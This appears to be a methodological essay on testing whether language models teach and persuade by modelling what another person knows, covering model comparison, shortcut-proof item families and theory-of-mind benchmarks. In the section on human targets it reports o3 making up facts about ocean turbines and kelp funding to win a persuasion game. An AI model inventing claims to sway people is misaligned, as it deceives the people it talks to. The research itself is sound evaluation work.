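Noise in the teacher's choices can move the apparent switch point. With $\beta$ at 1 and E at 7, the Bayes-Optimal Teacher reveals A→D only 47% of the time, because S→B and B→E take 24% each. A tester who looked for the value of E at which A→D drops below half of all choices would get about 6.6 and might conclude that the teacher does no inverse planning. Comparing A→D with B→E alone is safer, because the Bayes-Optimal Teacher reveals these two equally often when E is 9, however noisy its choices are.

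The other is the teacher's assumption about learners in general. A flat prior gives the learner a 50% chance of knowing any given edge. If the teacher assumes a different chance, $q$, the Bayes-Optimal Teacher switches at $3/q + 3$ and the model without inverse planning at $3/q$. A teacher that does no inverse planning and assumes that learners know a third of the edges therefore switches at 9, just as the Bayes-Optimal Teacher does with a flat prior. The tester can remove this ambiguity by telling the teacher that the learner has a 50% chance of knowing each edge.

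### How much a better fit is worth

To compare how well the strategies fit, Harootonian and colleagues used the Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC:

$$\text{BIC} = -2\ln \hat{L} + k \ln T$$

$\hat{L}$ is the probability that a strategy, with its best-fitting parameter values, gives to all the teacher's actual choices, $k$ is the number of those parameters, and $T$ is the number of trials. A lower score is better. The second term penalizes adjustable parameters. Over 40 trials, each one adds about 3.7 points to the score, so Reward plus Depth, with its two weights, has to fit noticeably better than the Reward Heuristic to beat it.

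A difference between two scores is easier to interpret as odds. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) approximates a model's log evidence by multiplying its BIC by −0.5. By that conversion, a gap of 10 points means odds of about 150 to 1 if the two models were equally plausible to begin with.

The five-edge graph shows roughly how many trials such a gap requires. With E at 7 and $\beta$ fixed at 1, the Bayes-Optimal Teacher reveals A→D with a probability of 0.47, and a teacher choosing at random does so with a probability of 0.2. Each A→D choice therefore favours the Bayes-Optimal Teacher by about 1.7 BIC points, and six in a row produce a gap of 10. But a Bayes-Optimal Teacher with this much noise would choose A→D only about half the time. Across all its choices, the gap grows by an average of about 0.8 points per trial, so reaching 10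 takes about 13 trials. Neither count includes the penalty for estimating $\beta$.

Beating random choice is also a weak test. Each A→D choice is worth 1.4 points against the model without inverse planning, also with $\beta$ at 1, but it may be worth nothing against a strategy that makes the same choice for a different reason.

### A rival that the study did not fit

One such strategy, the *local repair rule*, is a simple form of the earlier rule that picks out valuable circles next to the learner's route. It compares each edge the learner took with the other edges from the same circle, then reveals the alternative whose destination is worth the most extra points. In the five-edge graph, S→B leads to a circle worth 1 point more than A, and A→D leads to one worth 3 points more than C, so the rule reveals A→D.

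The local repair rule gives the same hint whatever E is worth, because it looks only at the circles next to the route. It agrees with the Bayes-Optimal Teacher for every value of E up to 9, so only items with E above 9 can expose it. An item that catches the Reward Heuristic is not enough. When E is 7, the Reward Heuristic chooses badly, but the local repair rule still gives the ideal hint without estimating what the learner knows.

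Suppose the comparison had included the local repair rule, with its utility for an edge equal to the size of the improvement, or zero if there is none. With $\beta$ at 1, the rule reveals A→D with a probability of 0.78, compared with 0.47 for the Bayes-Optimal Teacher, so each A→D choice would favour the rule by about 1 BIC point. These choices would then be evidence against inverse planning, although they looked like evidence for it when the alternative was guessing.

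The rule is also one that a language model could have picked up from the study's instructions. Harootonian and colleagues do not make this comparison, but anyone can check it against the examples they print. The four examples of good advice recommend six edges in all. Five of these leave a circle on the learner's route and lead to one worth more than the circle the learner went to next. The exception is the edge from 5 to 8 in the last example, where the learner never visited circle 5, and even there the rule finds the other recommended edge. (One of the printed routes contains a step from 2 to 8, which is not an edge in the graph. This count treats it as a slip for 5 to 8.)

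The match is imperfect. In two of the four examples, the recommended advice and the edge from 0 to 1 tie under the rule because they offer equally large improvements. The examples also fit the Reward Heuristic, which most of the models did not adopt. So they show only that a model could have learned local repair from the prompt, and nobody knows whether any model did. Researchers could find out without new runs by fitting the rule to the choices already recorded.

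A model's score can't show whether a researcher has left out a rival. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) point out that the winner is only the best of the models that were included, and that there are infinitely many others. They advise researchers to include competitors with a real chance of winning and to fit them as carefully as the model they favour.

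The problem also occurs with established tasks. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, a system in which AI agents write models of human behaviour, design experiments to distinguish between them and run the experiments online. The researchers tried it on three well-studied tasks, including judging which of two series of coin flips looks more random. In all three, the agents wrote models that predicted people's responses better than leading models from the literature did. For two of the tasks, the researchers confirmed this on a follow-up experiment or on items that the system had not used. A comparison limited to the published models would have picked one that predicted responses less well than the agents' model.

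A model that fits better can be harder to interpret. The best-fitting model of coin-flip judgements has 17 parameters for the whole group and six more for each participant, while the most complex of the published models it outperformed has seven in total. A teaching rule with that many parameters might fit a language model's hints closely without showing whether the language model represents the learner.

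Wilson and Collins also recommend simulating the best-scoring model with its fitted parameters and checking whether it reproduces patterns in the real data that the fitting did not target. In one of their examples, a model that only repeats earlier choices got the better score, but it ignored rewards and so could not reproduce how the simulated learner changed its choices when a good option turned bad. For the five-edge graph, the teacher's mistakes are one such pattern. With E at 7, a noisy Bayes-Optimal Teacher that misses A→D should reveal S→B and B→E equally often. A noisy Reward Heuristic should strongly prefer B→E, and a noisy local repair rule should prefer S→B.

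### Check the design on simulated teachers

Before spending money on real runs, a tester can use *model recovery* to check whether the items and the analysis would identify the right strategy. The tester simulates teachers that follow each strategy, fits all the strategies to each simulated teacher's choices, and counts how often the true one wins. These counts go in a table called a *confusion matrix*, with the true strategies as rows and the winning strategies as columns. If the design works, nearly all the cases lie on the diagonal.

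In one demonstration by Wilson and Collins, five models of how people choose between two slot machines produced 1,000 choices per simulated person. The most complex model was the best fit for only 30% of the data sets it had generated. Making the simulated people less noisy made the models much easier to tell apart. A recovery test should therefore use the amount of noise found in the real data, which could differ a great deal between language models.

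Published recovery rates vary widely. In *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026), the best-recovered model was correctly identified for 98% of the data sets it had generated, and the worst for 68%. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) reports that model comparison often favored simpler related models on data its fullest model had generated, probably because the fullest model contained all their rules. Reward plus Depth is in a similar position because it contains both the Reward Heuristic and the Depth heuristic. The paper on the twelve language models reports no recovery test and takes its fitting procedure from the earlier study of human teachers.

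For the five-edge graph, a tester can calculate a small confusion matrix without simulation. The tester takes one choice from a teacher that follows either the Bayes-Optimal Teacher or the local repair rule, with $\beta$ at 1, and credits it to whichever strategy made that choice more probable. With E at 7, this identifies a local repair teacher 86% of the time, but a Bayes-Optimal Teacher only 48% of the time. With E at 15, it identifies the local repair teacher 86% of the time and the Bayes-Optimal Teacher 93% of the time.

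A confusion matrix shows how often each true strategy gets each verdict, but a tester with real data knows only the verdict. Wilson and Collins therefore suggest also calculating the probability that the strategy named in the verdict generated the data. If both strategies are equally common and E is 7, a verdict of "local repair" is correct only 62% of the time, because so many noisy Bayes-Optimal Teachers also receive it. When E is 15, it is correct 93% of the time.

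Choosing E = 15 over E = 7 is a simple case of *stimulus optimization*, which means searching for the items on which the rivals disagree most. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) used it to compare nine image-recognition systems as models of human vision. Ordinary handwritten digits did little to tell them apart, because systems that worked in quite different ways all recognized the digits almost perfectly. The researchers instead generated images that one system confidently classified as, say, a 7 and another as a 3. At least one of the two systems therefore had to disagree with what people saw in the image.

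Their measure of disagreement also applies to teaching. Given two strategies and two edges, an item's score is the smaller of the probability that the first strategy reveals one edge and the probability that the second reveals the other. An item scores well only if each strategy is fairly likely to reveal a different edge, which rules out items where one strategy strongly favors an edge and the other chooses nearly at random.

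A later study, *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), compared this approach with more common ways of choosing items. It tested which of six models best predicted how different two faces look to people. Pairs of faces chosen to make the models disagree produced a clear winner, but randomly chosen pairs and a systematic sample did not.

With more than two rivals, a tester can choose items by *expected information gain*, which here means how much the teacher's answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about which strategy it uses. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to set the payoff rates in a slot-machine task. In simulations, these designs recovered the true model more often than designs based on a well-known earlier experiment.

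Like the fits they support, these searches separate only the strategies on the list. Suppose a tester varies E to find values where the Bayes-Optimal Teacher disagrees with both the Reward Heuristic and the model without inverse planning. The search will return values between 6 and 9, where the local repair rule, which was not on the list, gives the same hint as the Bayes-Optimal Teacher.

Prystawski and colleagues used a check that a tester could adapt to look for such gaps. They removed one known model from the list, generated responses from it, and tested whether their system could recover a model close to the one removed. It did so reliably in all three tasks. A tester of AI teachers could likewise simulate a teacher that uses local repair and fit only the eight strategies from the study. On the five-edge graph with E at 7, the analysis would identify the simulated teacher as a Bayes-Optimal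 Teacher.

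## Build task families on which shortcuts fail

A teacher can pass one difficult item without modeling its learner, by luck or because a shortcut happens to give the right hint. Raising E to 15 in the five-edge graph makes the local repair rule fail, but the rule would pass with an added exception, such as "unless a circle elsewhere is worth more than 9, in which case reveal the way there".

A shortcut with one extra clause is a simple explanation for a teacher's success on one item. But if every known shortcut fails on several hundred items, and each failure needs a different correction, a shortcut would need a separate clause for each item to succeed on them all. A teacher that infers what the learner knows can get them all right with one procedure. Inference is therefore the simplest remaining explanation for success across such a family, although a high-capacity heuristic with enough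 clauses is still possible.

Failures on shortcut-proof items matter even when they are rare. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, imagines a machine that answers 100 questions like 3 × 7 correctly and then completely fails on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but the one failure suggests that it memorized answers and never learned to multiply. A tester should therefore report results on shortcut-proof items separately from results on ordinary ones.

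A tester can build such a family in six steps:

1. List the shortcuts a teacher might use, including saying nothing, saying everything and choosing at random.
2. Write each shortcut as a program that takes an item and returns a hint.
3. Generate items with a constraint solver, which is a program that searches for cases meeting stated conditions. The conditions are that the ideal teacher's hint works and that every shortcut scores at chance across the family.
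4. Balance surface features, such as names, topics and the position of the right answer, so that none of them predicts the answer.
5. Hold back fresh items that no model could have seen.
6. Search for new shortcuts that pass, add them to the list and generate the items again.

The third step requires chance performance because a teacher could also exploit constant failure. If the Reward Heuristic's edge were wrong on every item, a teacher could beat chance by ruling out that edge, without considering the learner.

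### A game in which telling everything fails

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) follows much of this procedure in a persuasion game called MindGames. A persuader exchanges messages with a target, who must choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader's goal is to get a particular proposal chosen. This differs from a teacher's goal, but like a teacher, the persuader has to decide which facts to tell someone whose knowledge it may first have to work out.

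Each of the three proposals raises, lowers or does not affect three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, and the target knows five. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of the three things, and it chooses the proposal that looks best given the facts it knows.

In the basic version, the target is a program called the "rational bot". It answers truthfully when the persuader asks what it knows or likes, but volunteers nothing. It believes every fact it is told and ignores rhetoric.

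Let $K$ be the five facts the target knows and $R$ a particular two of the four it lacks. If the persuader wants proposal A, the solver looks for games that meet three conditions:

$$\text{choice}(K) = C, \qquad \text{choice}(K \cup R) = A, \qquad \text{choice}(\text{all nine}) = B$$

The persuader must get the target to choose proposal A. If it reveals nothing, the target stays with C, and if it reveals everything, the target chooses B. Praising only A also fails. The researchers included a third proposal so that simple heuristics, such as revealing everything, wouldn't work. In one game, the persuader wins by revealing that A speeds up development, which the target likes, and that C reduces safety. If it also reveals that B increases both speed and public trust, the target switches to B.

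The researchers generated 10,000 such games and drew 100 of them at random. They gave each proposal three attributes because two would have allowed only 56 combinations of values and information, while three allow tens of thousands.

They also calculated how often a persuader would win by revealing facts at random. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two spoil the result and five make no difference. For $n$ random picks, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is:

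$$\frac{7^n - 2 \cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

There are $9^n$ equally likely sequences of picks, and $7^n$ of them avoid both spoiling facts. For each of the two necessary facts, the formula subtracts the $6^n$ sequences that also miss that fact. It then adds back the $5^n$ that miss both, because it has subtracted them twice. The resulting probability peaks at about 7.5%, when $n$ is 6. The researchers rounded this up to 10% for their first tests and used 7.5% later.

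Other shortcuts do better than random disclosure. A persuader could ask which facts the target lacks, but not what the target values, and then reveal two of the four missing facts at random. Given the same count of necessary and spoiling facts, this persuader would win one game in six. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline does not rule out simple heuristics. A tester could measure how often such heuristics win by running them as programs on all 100 games.

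### What o3 did with the rational bot

A second paper, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in the "revealed" condition, but had to find out by asking in the "hidden" condition. Experiment 1 used the rational bot, with about 200 games per condition, and compared o3 with 124 people from the earlier study. The table also includes two later experiments with human targets.

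| Target | Persuader | Won, hidden | Won, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot (Experiment 1) | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot (Experiment 1) | People | 29% | 22% |
| People given values to act on (Experiment 2) | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People given values to act on (Experiment 2) | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values (Experiment 3) | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values (Experiment 3) | People | 37% | 54% |

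Against the bot, o3 did much better than people when it could see the target's mental states, but no better than random disclosure when it could not. The messages suggest that this was because o3 asked too few questions about what the target knew or wanted and disclosed too many facts. With mental states hidden, o3 asked an average of 4.7 such questions per game and disclosed 5.3 facts, although two well-chosen facts are enough to win. People asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts. With mental states revealed, o3 asked 3.3 questions and disclosed 4.0 facts, while people asked 3.4 questions and disclosed 2.4 facts.

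Moore and colleagues attribute the gap to two styles of theory of mind. In the *causal* style, a persuader represents beliefs and desires as causes of what the target does. It can therefore notice when it lacks information about them, ask for it, and work out how a disclosure would change the target's choice. In the *associative* style, a persuader has learned which signs of a mental state go with which behaviour. That is enough in the revealed condition, where it can match the target's stated likes to each proposal's effects. The researchers think that people use both styles and that o3 has only the associative one.

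They also list other explanations. o3 may be poor at planning over several steps, holding many facts in mind or keeping track of who knows what. It may also be used to cooperative partners, and the bot barely cooperates. The bot also relies on another language model, GPT-4o, to recognize questions and disclosures. In a check of 74 messages, a human rater found disclosures in 34, and GPT-4o missed them in 8 of those.

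The results fit the explanation that o3 started disclosing before it had collected the information it needed. Neither classifier errors nor a more general inability to compare three proposals can easily explain the gap, because o3 won most of its games in the revealed condition, which used the same classifier.

The 2025 study supports this reading with an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, which won 78% of its revealed games and about 20% of its hidden ones. It won 60% of hidden games when the researchers showed it a transcript of a well-played game before it started, and 80% when they made it choose on every turn between asking and disclosing. These figures come from only 20 games each, but they suggest that o1-preview could use a target's answers once it had them. The simpler models, GPT-4o and two Llama models, asked more questions under these variants but won no more often.

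So the hidden condition is a good test of whether a system seeks out what it doesn't know about someone, but a poorer test of whether it can represent what it has found out. Graph Teaching falls between the two conditions, because the teacher can neither see what the learner knows nor ask about it. o3's 6% therefore doesn't contradict Harootonian and colleagues' finding that most of the models they tested taught like the Bayes-Optimal Teacher. Neither MindGames paper tested a model newer than o3, and models from late 2026 may well ask more questions.

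### Good results without a model of the other person

When people replaced the bot as the target, o3 became an effective persuader even with mental states hidden. In Experiment 2, the targets were given values to act on and a bonus for choosing well. In Experiment 3, they acted on their own values, which the researchers had measured with a survey. o3 won more often than human persuaders in all four comparisons, but its lead was statistically significant only in the two revealed conditions. The samples are also small. The 94% in the table comes from 18 games, because the researchers excluded games in which the target's first choice did not fit the target's values, about half of all games in these two experiments.

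o3 had not started to ask about its targets. With mental states hidden, it asked 0.4 questions per game in Experiment 2 and 0.6 in Experiment 3. Moore and colleagues also calculated what the rational bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. In the hidden games of Experiment 2, both o3 and the human persuaders would have won only 2% of the time.

They must have won in other ways. Human targets volunteered information about what they wanted. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot stuck to its earlier favourite, while people could give way to the persuader. o3 could also simply argue for a proposal. In one conversation about ocean energy, it told the target that the turbines' frames would act as artificial reefs and that 2% of revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds. It made these details up, since the game had given it only the direction of each proposal's effects.

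In Experiment 2, the proposal the targets ended up with was better than the one the bot would have chosen in 19% of games and worse in almost none, so the targets were not just gullible.

A tutor's results with real students are open to the same doubt, because a student who explains what is confusing or ignores unhelpful hints can make progress even if the tutor has no model of them. A programmed learner doesn't give this help, so it is less realistic but better for finding out how the tutor chooses.

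### Altered stories

Earlier tests for shortcuts used stories from child psychology. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 completed the story this way with a probability of 99%. Michal Kosinski, who ran the test, took such results as evidence of theory of mind.

Ullman changed the stories so that the usual answer became wrong. In one story, Sam looks at a bag falsely labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave a 95% probability that Sam believed the bag held chocolate even when the bag was transparent, 98% when she could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket. A rule such as "people believe the label" or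 "people think things are where they were first" would explain most of these answers.

Such results can also be fragile, so one wording of one story is weak evidence about a model. Ullman first reported that GPT-3.5 gave a second wrong answer for the transparent bag, then traced the error to an extra space in the prompt. Without the space, the model favored the right answer.

A more serious objection is that some failures reflect a poor grasp of the physical world, not of minds. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) presents the argument that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. It may therefore fail to infer that Sam can see the popcorn, even if it could reason correctly about her beliefs once it knew that.

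*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding the missing steps one at a time to 14 stories about transparent containers. GPT-4 was right about 20% of the time on the original versions. Adding that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container raised accuracy to 40%, and adding that she also recognized what was inside raised it to 90%. That last addition raised GPT-3.5 only to 54%, slightly above chance. Control sentences of similar length helped GPT-4 much less. Its accuracy was 27%, for example, when the added sentence said that the character recognized what the label said.

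Spelling out implications therefore removed most of GPT-4's errors, but GPT-4 had to be told that someone who looks at a thing recognizes it, not that transparent containers are see-through. That is already an inference about a mind, so stating it comes close to giving the answer. The objection also barely applies to the story about Mark, where nobody has to see through anything.

Testers can use this method to check any surprising failure. If a model passes once the prompt states an implication, the original item partly tested whether the model could infer it. Testers also need to test people. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) note in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that adults sometimes fail altered stories, so a model's failure does not automatically distinguish it from a human reader.

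Newer models handle most of the alterations. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) tested reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Claude, on changes like Ullman's. They got the answers completely wrong on only two kinds of story. In one, the object is moved into a transparent container, and in the other, it is moved on top of a container instead of inside, so the returning character would see it at once. The paper argues that the models failed because noticing the difference requires picturing the scene, although in one of these cases Claude's reasoning summary called the story a "classic false belief task", which looks like a learned template.

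### Stories found by search

Writing altered stories by hand is slow, and developers can adjust their models to pass a few published examples. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ExploreToM, a system that automatically builds stories from a fixed set of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a fact. Characters can also watch in secret or become distracted without anyone noticing. After every action, a program updates its record of what is true and what each character believes, so the answers don't depend on a language model's judgement. In a human check of 100 questions, 99% of the answers matched the program's.

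The system then uses A* search to find stories that a particular model gets wrong. It extends a story three actions at a time, asks the model questions about each version, and continues with the versions on which the model did worst. It also favors stories that can still meet requirements such as the number of characters.

Stories made at random would have been a poor test. In at least 78% of the random stories that Sclar and colleagues examined, all the characters ended up with the same beliefs. A model could answer every question about such a story by reporting what was true, without tracking what anyone knew. A task family therefore needs conditions that rule out shortcuts, not just many items.

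The paper is best known for two low scores, 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B, which are the worst results among 18 sets of stories that each allow different actions. On a broader sample of the stories built to defeat them, GPT-4o was right 61% of the time and Llama 57%. Even these scores don't measure how often the models fail in general, because the search kept the stories on which they failed.

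The models did worse on questions that did not require tracking beliefs. About half of the questions had the same answer whichever character they asked about, so keeping track of events was enough to answer them. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions on which characters differed. Llama showed the same pattern, with 31% and 49%. The search had found stories that were hard to follow. Finding items that a model fails does not show which explanation the failures support. That requires items built so that a named shortcut fails on them. *OSCToM*, a later system published in 2026 that uses reinforcement learning to generate difficult stories, faces the same problem.

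Scores from 2026 are much higher, although on a different task. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf et al., 2026) turned ExploreToM's story language into a planning exercise. A model must move people and objects to achieve a goal, such as making Liam believe Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and outperformed the human participants. The other five models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four Claude models, did not outperform them.

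GPT-5's success varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel, a hospital and a military base, although the same goals appeared in each. This is a reason to balance surface features, since the setting should not affect a teacher that reasons only about who saw what. The researchers built their goals from templates and did not search for difficult ones, so the 80% is not comparable with the 9%.

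These studies also show why a tester should hold back fresh items. Sclar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on their generated stories, and its score on ToMi, an older false-belief benchmark, rose from 68% to 95%. The model may have learned to track beliefs or just to handle stories of this type. Models also recognize this type of story. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models were asked to predict how people would answer a story with four containers. GPT-5 cited published findings, mostly from studies with two containers, in 46% to 62% of its reasoning traces. It predicted that people would choose the original container 80–85% of the time, but they chose it 59–71% of the time. Citing research was reasonable because the question was about human participants, but the findings did not fit the new design.

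### A family of teaching graphs

The same approach works for Graph Teaching. The most useful condition is to pair the same graph with different routes that call for different hints. The Reward Heuristic, the Depth Heuristic, the two puzzle-solving methods and the prior-only model all ignore the route, so they give the same hint each time the graph appears and can't be right on every route. The condition also catches any other rule that ignores the route, including ones nobody has thought of. Catching rules that use the route requires further conditions.

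A graph with seven edges can meet both requirements. S (worth 0 points) leads to A (1), B (2) and G (4). A leads to C (4) and D (6), B leads to E (8), and G leads to H (0). The learner takes S→A→C in the first item, earning 5 points, and S→A→D in the second, earning 7.

In the first item, the learner cannot know A→D, because it would then have earned 7 points, and it cannot know both S→B and B→E, because it would then have earned 10. Revealing A→D is certain to gain 2 points. Revealing either S→B or B→E has a one-in-three chance of gaining 5 points, an average gain of about 1.67. In the second item, the learner already knows A→D, so only the hints S→B and B→E can help.

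| Strategy | Learner went S→A→C | Learner went S→A→D |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-Optimal Teacher | A→D | S→B or B→E |
| No inverse planning | S→B or B→E | S→B or B→E |
| Prior only; Path average | S→B or B→E | S→B or B→E |
| Reward Heuristic; Reward plus Depth | B→E | B→E |
| Q-value | S→B | S→B |
| Depth | A→C, A→D, B→E or G→H | A→C, A→D, B→E or G→H |
| Local repair rule | S→G | S→G |

Only the Bayes-Optimal Teacher is guaranteed to get both items right. The local repair rule fails on both because G looks much better than A but leads to nothing worthwhile, so a learner who knew all about G could still sensibly avoid it.

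A task family needs more than two items because a new shortcut can pass both. For example, the rule "if a richer circle lies beside the learner's last step, reveal the way to it; otherwise use the Reward Heuristic" gives the right hint on both items without estimating what the learner knows. It fails on a third item, where E is worth 10 instead of 8 and the learner goes S→A→C. Revealing S→B or B→E then gains 7 points with a probability of one third, which is better on average than the certain 2 points from A→D, but the rule still reveals A→D.

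In the first item, the Reward Heuristic's hint has a Teaching Score of 0.83, so a teacher using it would look nearly ideal. Longer branches let the solver require that each shortcut's wrong hints be worth much less than the best hint. If the learner needs three edges to reach the rich circle and is missing at least one of them, the chance that one particular edge completes the path falls from one third to one seventh.

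A full family would contain hundreds of such graphs, with point values on both sides of each switch. The best hint should come equally often near the top and the bottom of the graph, on and off the learner's route, and early and late in the list of edges. On some items, all the strategies should choose the same hint, to check that the teacher understands the task.

The family should also borrow the revealed condition from MindGames. In half of the runs, the tester would tell the teacher which edges the learner knows. If the teacher still fails, it has trouble planning a route or comparing gains. If it succeeds only when told, it can use a description of the learner's knowledge but did not infer that knowledge from the route.

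Harootonian and colleagues did not test such a task family, and nobody appears to have published results from one as of December 2026. A solver could use the formulas for their eight strategies, so much of the preparation is done.

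## Separate rewarding-looking options from informative ones

The most useful fact to teach is often next to a large reward, because learners gain most from learning how to reach something valuable. A teacher that simply favors large numbers will therefore often choose well and seem to understand what its learner doesn't know.

Pairing one graph with different routes shows when a teacher ignores the learner completely. It is less useful for measuring how much a teacher that does consider the learner still favours large numbers. To measure that, a tester needs items in which the size of the rewards varies independently of what the learner doesn't know.

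### Reward, information and benefit

Three quantities can make an edge seem worth revealing. *Reward salience* is how much the edge stands out because of the points at its ends, regardless of the learner. *Information gain* is how much the hint is expected to add to what the learner knows. For a single edge, it depends on the chance that the learner doesn't know that edge. *Teaching utility* is how much the hint is expected to raise the learner's score. The values below are for the five-edge graph, with E worth 7 points and a learner who went S→A→C.

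| Edge | Points at its ends | Chance the learner lacks it | Teaching utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| S→A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A→C | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| S→B | 2 | 2/3 | 2.33 |
| A→D | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| B→E | 9 | 2/3 | 2.33 |

This learner certainly doesn't know A→D. B→E has a much larger reward, but there is a one-in-three chance that the learner already knows it. Comparing S→B with B→E is useful because they have the same information gain and utility but very different rewards. A teacher that reveals B→E much more often than S→B is responding to the rewards.

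Information gain and teaching utility are harder to separate. Take any edge $x$ that is not on the learner's route, and sort the possible sets of known edges into pairs that differ only in whether they include $x$. If $x$ would not improve the learner's route, both sets in the pair fit what the learner did, and under a flat prior they are equally likely. If $x$ would improve the route, only the set without $x$ fits. Leaving ties aside, it follows that

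$$h(x) = 2p(x) - 1, \qquad U(x) = h(x)\,g(x)$$

where $p$ is the chance that the learner lacks the edge, $h$ is the chance that revealing it helps, and $g$ is the average gain when it does. For B→E, $p$ is 2/3, so $h$ is 1/3, and with a gain of 7 points the utility is 7/3, as in the table.

In this task, an edge that is more likely to be new to the learner is also more likely to help. Only the size of the gain can vary independently. To test a fact that is certain to be both new and useless, the tester has to give the teacher extra information, such as that the learner has never seen a particular edge in a low-reward part of the graph. A teacher that fills gaps in the learner's knowledge whether or not doing so helps might reveal that edge, but the Bayes-Optimal Teacher would not.

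### A graph that crosses reward with information

A crossed design includes every combination of high and low reward with high and low information gain. One graph with nine edges can include all four combinations. The start, S, leads to A (4 points) and F (0). A leads to B (0), which leads to C (2), D (3) and E (5). F leads to G (1), which leads to H (4) and I (2). The learner goes S→A→B→C and earns 6 points.

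This learner cannot know B→D or B→E, since taking either edge would have earned it more. Its route doesn't show whether it knows the edges on the other side, where the best total is 5.

| Edge | Points at its ends | Chance the learner lacks it | Teaching utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| B→E | 5 (high) | 1 (high) | 3 |
| B→D | 3 (low) | 1 (high) | 1 |
| G→H | 5 (high) | 1/2 (low) | 0 |
| G→I | 3 (low) | 1/2 (low) | 0 |

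All four edges are in the bottom row, so a preference for low edges cannot explain a choice among them. Mirror images and a shuffled list of edges control for other position effects.

The Reward Heuristic is equally likely to reveal B→E and G→H. A teacher that reveals whatever the learner is most likely to lack is equally likely to reveal B→E and B→D. The Bayes-Optimal Teacher is most likely to reveal B→E, then B→D. The most informative comparison is between B→D and G→H, because B→D has a modest reward but is sure to help the learner, while G→H has a larger reward but can't help. With $\beta$ at 1, the Bayes-Optimal Teacher reveals B→D 2.7 times as often as G→H, while the Reward Heuristic reveals G→H 7.4 times as often as B→D.

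The gain still rises with the reward here, because E is worth more than D in both. To break that link, a second version of the graph can move two of A's points to B, reduce E to 3 points and leave out D. The learner still earns 6 points, and B→E still has 5 points at its ends and is still certain to be new to the learner, but learning about it now gains the learner only 1 point. With $\beta$ again at 1, the Bayes-Optimal Teacher reveals B→E 28% of the time, down from 67%, while the Reward Heuristic's rate barely changes, from 32% to 34%.

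Over many such graphs, a tester can estimate how strongly each quantity affects a teacher's choices by giving each its own weight in the softmax rule:

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{\,w_R R(x) + w_I\, p(x) + w_U U(x)}}{\sum_{x'} e^{\,w_R R(x') + w_I\, p(x') + w_U U(x')}}$$

$R(x)$ is the number of points at the edge's two ends. The weights are easier to compare if the tester first puts the three quantities on a common scale. Only $w_R$ should be positive for a pure Reward Heuristic teacher, only $w_I$ for a teacher that simply fills gaps, and only $w_U$ for the Bayes-Optimal Teacher. A teacher with positive $w_U$ and $w_R$ considers the benefit to the learner but also favors large numbers. A test that picks a single winning strategy would hide this combination.

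A positive $w_U$ does not establish that the teacher has a learner model. On the nine-edge graph, the local repair rule, the model without inverse planning and the path-average model also choose B→E. The local repair rule assigns the same values as the Bayes-Optimal Teacher, 3 for B→E and 1 for B→D. This overlap is partly unavoidable, because an edge is certain to be unknown only if it would improve the route without any other new edge, so it must start from a circle on the route. The crossed design measures attraction to reward, and testing for the other rivals requires the paired routes and distant rewards of the earlier task family.

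### When the weights can't be trusted

If the quantities remain correlated, the model can't separate their effects. Across the edges of the five-edge graph, reward and information gain correlate at 0.59, and information gain and utility at 0.99. On the nine-edge graph, these correlations fall to 0.09 and 0.70. In ordinary regression with two predictors, a correlation of $r$ multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by $1/(1 - r^2)$. This factor is about 73 for the 0.99 correlation and about 2 for the 0.70, and the effect in a choice model should be broadly similar. Both weights then have wide margins of error, and the estimates swing or change sign when the tester drops a few items. The two quantities together may predict choices well even though neither weight differs reliably from zero. New graphs with a lower correlation are a better remedy than the many more runs needed on the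 same graphs.

Ceiling effects can also hide an intervention that works, because a teacher that already scores 0.97 can gain at most 0.03. When scores are near 1 in every condition, any visible effects are declines. In the choice model, if a teacher always picks the best edge, a larger $w_U$ always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit and its margin of error grows with it. Harder items, on which the best edge is only slightly better than the next, produce some informative errors.

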